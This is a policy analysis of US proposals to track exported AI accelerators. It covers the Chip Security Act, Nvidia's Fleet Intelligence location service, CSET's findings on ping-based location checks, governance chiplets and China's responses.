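The act falls far short of requiring a chiplet in every advanced accelerator. An AI developer that trained its models in Texas would have no new duties, however large its training runs. The act also exempts companies that only manufacture chips designed by others, whereas a chiplet mandate would have to place duties on the factories and packaging companies that handle the parts.

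The act covers only exports because its supporters want to stop China from obtaining US technology, and accelerators that stay in the US do not pose that risk. Political support for the act therefore does not automatically extend to domestic oversight. US companies that accept tracking of their foreign customers might still strongly oppose metering of their own computation.

### Industry's objections

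When the sponsors introduced the act, they said the technology for it already existed. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents US chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Foster gave MIT Technology Review a different account in November. He said Nvidia representatives had indicated in technical discussions that the company could implement the measures, and he described their reaction as "Yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarizes the interview and notes that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to a request for confirmation.

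Foster co-leads the act, so he has an interest in presenting it as practical, but his account is plausible because the H100 can already sign attestations and the rest of a basic location check is software and servers. The two statements may also be about different things, with engineers confident that a ping will work and the trade association doubtful that companies could track every accelerator through several resales in countries with different privacy laws.

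The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* raises a separate objection, that mandatory tracking would give attackers new weaknesses to exploit. Nvidia has made a similar argument against kill switches. Location checks don't require the power to stop an accelerator, but an attacker who compromised the tracking servers could still learn where accelerators are, which many owners would consider a serious leak.

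The sponsors seem to have taken such objections seriously. An earlier version would have required exporters to notify Commerce if they had credible information that someone had diverted an accelerator or tampered with it. The June text lets Commerce decide whether to include a reporting duty in its rule. The amendment also directs Commerce to prioritize reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks when it develops later mechanisms.

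### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service for data-center GPUs, in December 2025. Customers can use it to locate their GPUs, monitor their condition and cryptographically verify their integrity, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the service estimates location from server data and communication delays.

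On November 30, 2026, three days before Huang's Senate testimony, Nvidia said that it would require neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence service. The service would let them verify the identity and location of their GPUs for US government audits. Nvidia also said that it would continue to check products at customers' sites. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) points out that Nvidia did not give a start date for the requirement.

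The service covers more than 100,000 GPUs, about as many as xAI put in its first Memphis data center in 2024. This shows that the software works outside a laboratory, though only on a small part of the world's supply. Most of those customers presumably installed it voluntarily, so its record is little evidence of how it would perform against an owner trying to deceive it.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes a report that cloud providers in the region must join a monitoring program to qualify as official Nvidia partners. Nvidia can enforce this requirement without a law because customers want its products and support. That gives it real influence over companies that expect to buy more GPUs, but much less over a shell company that buys once and disappears.

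### Resistance to oversight or to outside control

Nvidia's behavior fits the view that chipmakers mainly object to outsiders controlling the design. In August 2025 the company rejected any kill switch in its chips. Four months later it announced its own location software, which it now intends to make some customers use. Caliptra also fits this view, since chipmakers accepted that shared security block when they and their largest customers could decide what went into it.

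But the record also fits a simpler explanation, that chipmakers resist anything that might reduce their sales until resisting would cost them more. In 2025 Nvidia successfully lobbied to remove the Gain AI Act from the defense bill, though that earlier export measure concerned who could buy chips, not how Nvidia designed them. At the December hearing Senator Jim Banks said Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his bill and asked why the company now seemed to support it. Nvidia introduced its new tracking requirement only when Congress was close to imposing one and Huang was about to testify.

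Vendors probably want to protect both their control over design and their sales. If design control is the main concern, they might accept a common governance chiplet that they helped to design and could vote on. If sales matter more, they would accept it only if every competitor had to include it or if it opened markets that would otherwise be closed. A mandatory chiplet with an outside signing authority would give them reason to object on both grounds.

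Having an outside operator run the location servers would take control of the results away from Nvidia without changing the GPU, so Nvidia's response to that proposal would help show what it objects to. If Nvidia accepted, opposition to a governance chiplet would more likely concern the hardware itself. If it refused, even a well-designed chiplet would face the same dispute over who receives its reports.

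### What CSET found about location checks

Whether software tracking makes new hardware unnecessary depends on how well the tracking works. *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), concludes that regulators could deploy location checks at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". The checks would produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, but they have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention.

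The researchers judged each method by whether others can verify its results, how accurate and secure it is, and whether inspectors can repeat it. They favor a centralized system of pings, with physical inspections to follow up on suspicious results. They consider pings more robust than inventory software, video inspections or asking owners to mail in their chips. Pings also cost less than physical inspections and become more attractive as the number of accelerators grows.

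CSET recommends that regulators first let each company choose its own method, and require a specific one only after testing. One organization should be responsible for knowing where each accelerator is supposed to be, even after several resales. A third party certified by the Commerce Department should run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest. Nvidia has such a conflict in running Fleet Intelligence, because it profits from sales to the customers it monitors.

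According to Voltgrid News, CSET puts the accuracy of location checks at about 20 miles (32 kilometers) at best. Light covers 32 kilometers and back in about 0.2 milliseconds, so the system would have to account for nearly every network delay. This accuracy is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but it would not show whether someone had moved an accelerator to another building in Kuala Lumpur.

### How software tracking affects the case for a chiplet

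If the smuggler's 2,400 chips in the Malaysian case had been subject to pings, they would have stopped responding or responded too late once they left for China. Investigators would have had a lead within days, though they probably would not have recovered the chips. A chiplet that only responded to pings would have produced the same lead.

A more sophisticated smuggler would extract the keys before shipping the chips and leave a computer in Malaysia to answer checks for all 2,400. A governance chiplet could make this harder by protecting the keys better. But smugglers have little reason to extract keys while most accelerators aren't subject to any checks. Regulators could start with software checks, watch how smugglers respond, and then decide whether the keys need stronger protection.

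Software tracking therefore weakens the case for requiring a chiplet now, at least for export control. It is available years earlier than a chiplet, it can cover GPUs already in use, and it may be enough to counter the most common forms of smuggling. It could also make a chiplet easier to introduce later, because governments would already have the servers, register and legal duties in place and would need to replace only the part that holds the key.

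Location checks cannot do everything a chiplet might. If a Chinese company rents accelerators in a Malaysian data center, the chips stay where they are and the checks will still show a permitted location. The Commerce Department addressed this in November 2026 with rules on remote access instead of new hardware. Location software also cannot count the operations in a training run. None of the three bills proposed for the defense package would require such a count, so the tasks that best justify a data-path chiplet still have little support in Congress.

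Foster told MIT Technology Review that in the new year he intends to introduce a stricter bill, which would require an advanced GPU to have a license to operate, verified before the chip could connect. This requirement would be much closer to the operating licenses in the flexHEG designs. It would also revive the dispute over kill switches that the Chip Security Act avoided. A vendor could try to meet the requirement with firmware and keys on its own die.

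### China and other foreign buyers

China reacted to US proposals for chip tracking before any US law required it. On July 31, 2025, the country's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a GPU the company had designed to comply with US export limits. The regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

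Chinese authorities then went from asking questions to restricting purchases. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China. In November, Reuters reported that new data centers with state funding would have to use Chinese AI chips. China also wanted to build up its own chip industry, so fear of backdoors may not have been the main reason for these decisions. But it did give China a public justification for them, and a US-designed governance chiplet would strengthen that justification.

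China's refusal matters less to Nvidia than it would have a few years ago, because Nvidia has already lost much of its business there. It has told investors not to expect revenue from China, although it made $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips, and it has stopped selling the H200s that Washington licensed, as Faisal reports. A chiplet mandate could lose Nvidia few sales beyond those that export controls and Chinese policy have already prevented.

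A US mandate would, however, leave a growing share of China's computing power uncovered, because Chinese companies such as Huawei, Cambricon, Alibaba and Baidu design their own accelerators. US export rules can reach some foreign chips made with American technology, but Washington cannot make a Chinese designer include an American-approved component in chips made and used in China. If Chinese buyers switch to these chips, the mandate will cover less of the computing power that its supporters worry about most.

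Foreign buyers must accept US conditions or find another supplier. The November rules require a license to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, countries where Commerce sees a higher risk of diversion. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company that sells Nvidia systems in Malaysia, told Martin that honest customers there now face another layer of compliance and that he worries about "vilifying an entire region". He also said his company would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approval.

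The reseller's answer suggests that buyers may accept monitoring if it gets them accelerators faster, though he cannot speak for foreign governments. Under the Chip Security Act, Commerce would consider whether it could relax export limits for products with security mechanisms. Buyers would have less reason to accept monitoring if Huawei could supply comparable accelerators in large numbers without such conditions. The June text would let Commerce waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on US competitiveness and conflicted with national security, and if its other powers had failed to deal with a large enough supply of foreign chips that the requirements don't cover.

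### Three routes to a common part

A national law could require every US chip designer to use the same chiplet, including in accelerators sold in the United States. It would have to specify the part, the port on each vendor's compute die and who pays when a package fails. Congress has taken 19 months to bring a much less demanding act close to passage, even with unanimous committee support and a scandal that drew attention to smuggling. Legislators would also have to choose a chiplet design before anyone had tested it.

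Large buyers could act sooner by writing requirements into their contracts, as Microsoft and Google were expected to do with Caliptra, but they would have little reason to ask for a component that meters their own computation. A foreign government that fears hidden functions in American accelerators could insist on a security component that its own engineers can inspect. Inspection would not prove that the rest of the accelerator was safe, but the requirement might create demand, absent among US cloud companies, for a common design.

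Vendors can also impose rules on buyers by contract, as Nvidia does with its tracking requirement. Contracts are quick and flexible, but the vendor can change the terms whenever its interests change. They are unlikely to produce a standard part, because each vendor would prefer its own software and keys.

Of the three routes, only a treaty could cover Huawei as well as Nvidia. Each country that joined would need domestic laws to carry it out, so the treaty would face the problems of the legal route in every one of them. China would also have to accept the component in accelerators it makes for itself. It would probably insist on a Chinese-made version, as it did with the TPM, so the two sides would not use the same die.

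Some people inside AI companies want governments to prepare for such an agreement. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Many of them work for companies that would be subject to the resulting checks, so the letter is a sign that the industry is not united against verification. However, employees do not decide what their companies buy or lobby for, and the tools could be software, inspections or modified network cards rather than a chiplet. Negotiators would also need tools that Beijing trusted. Beijing is unlikely to trust Nvidia's tracking software, which reports to an American company for audits by an American agency.
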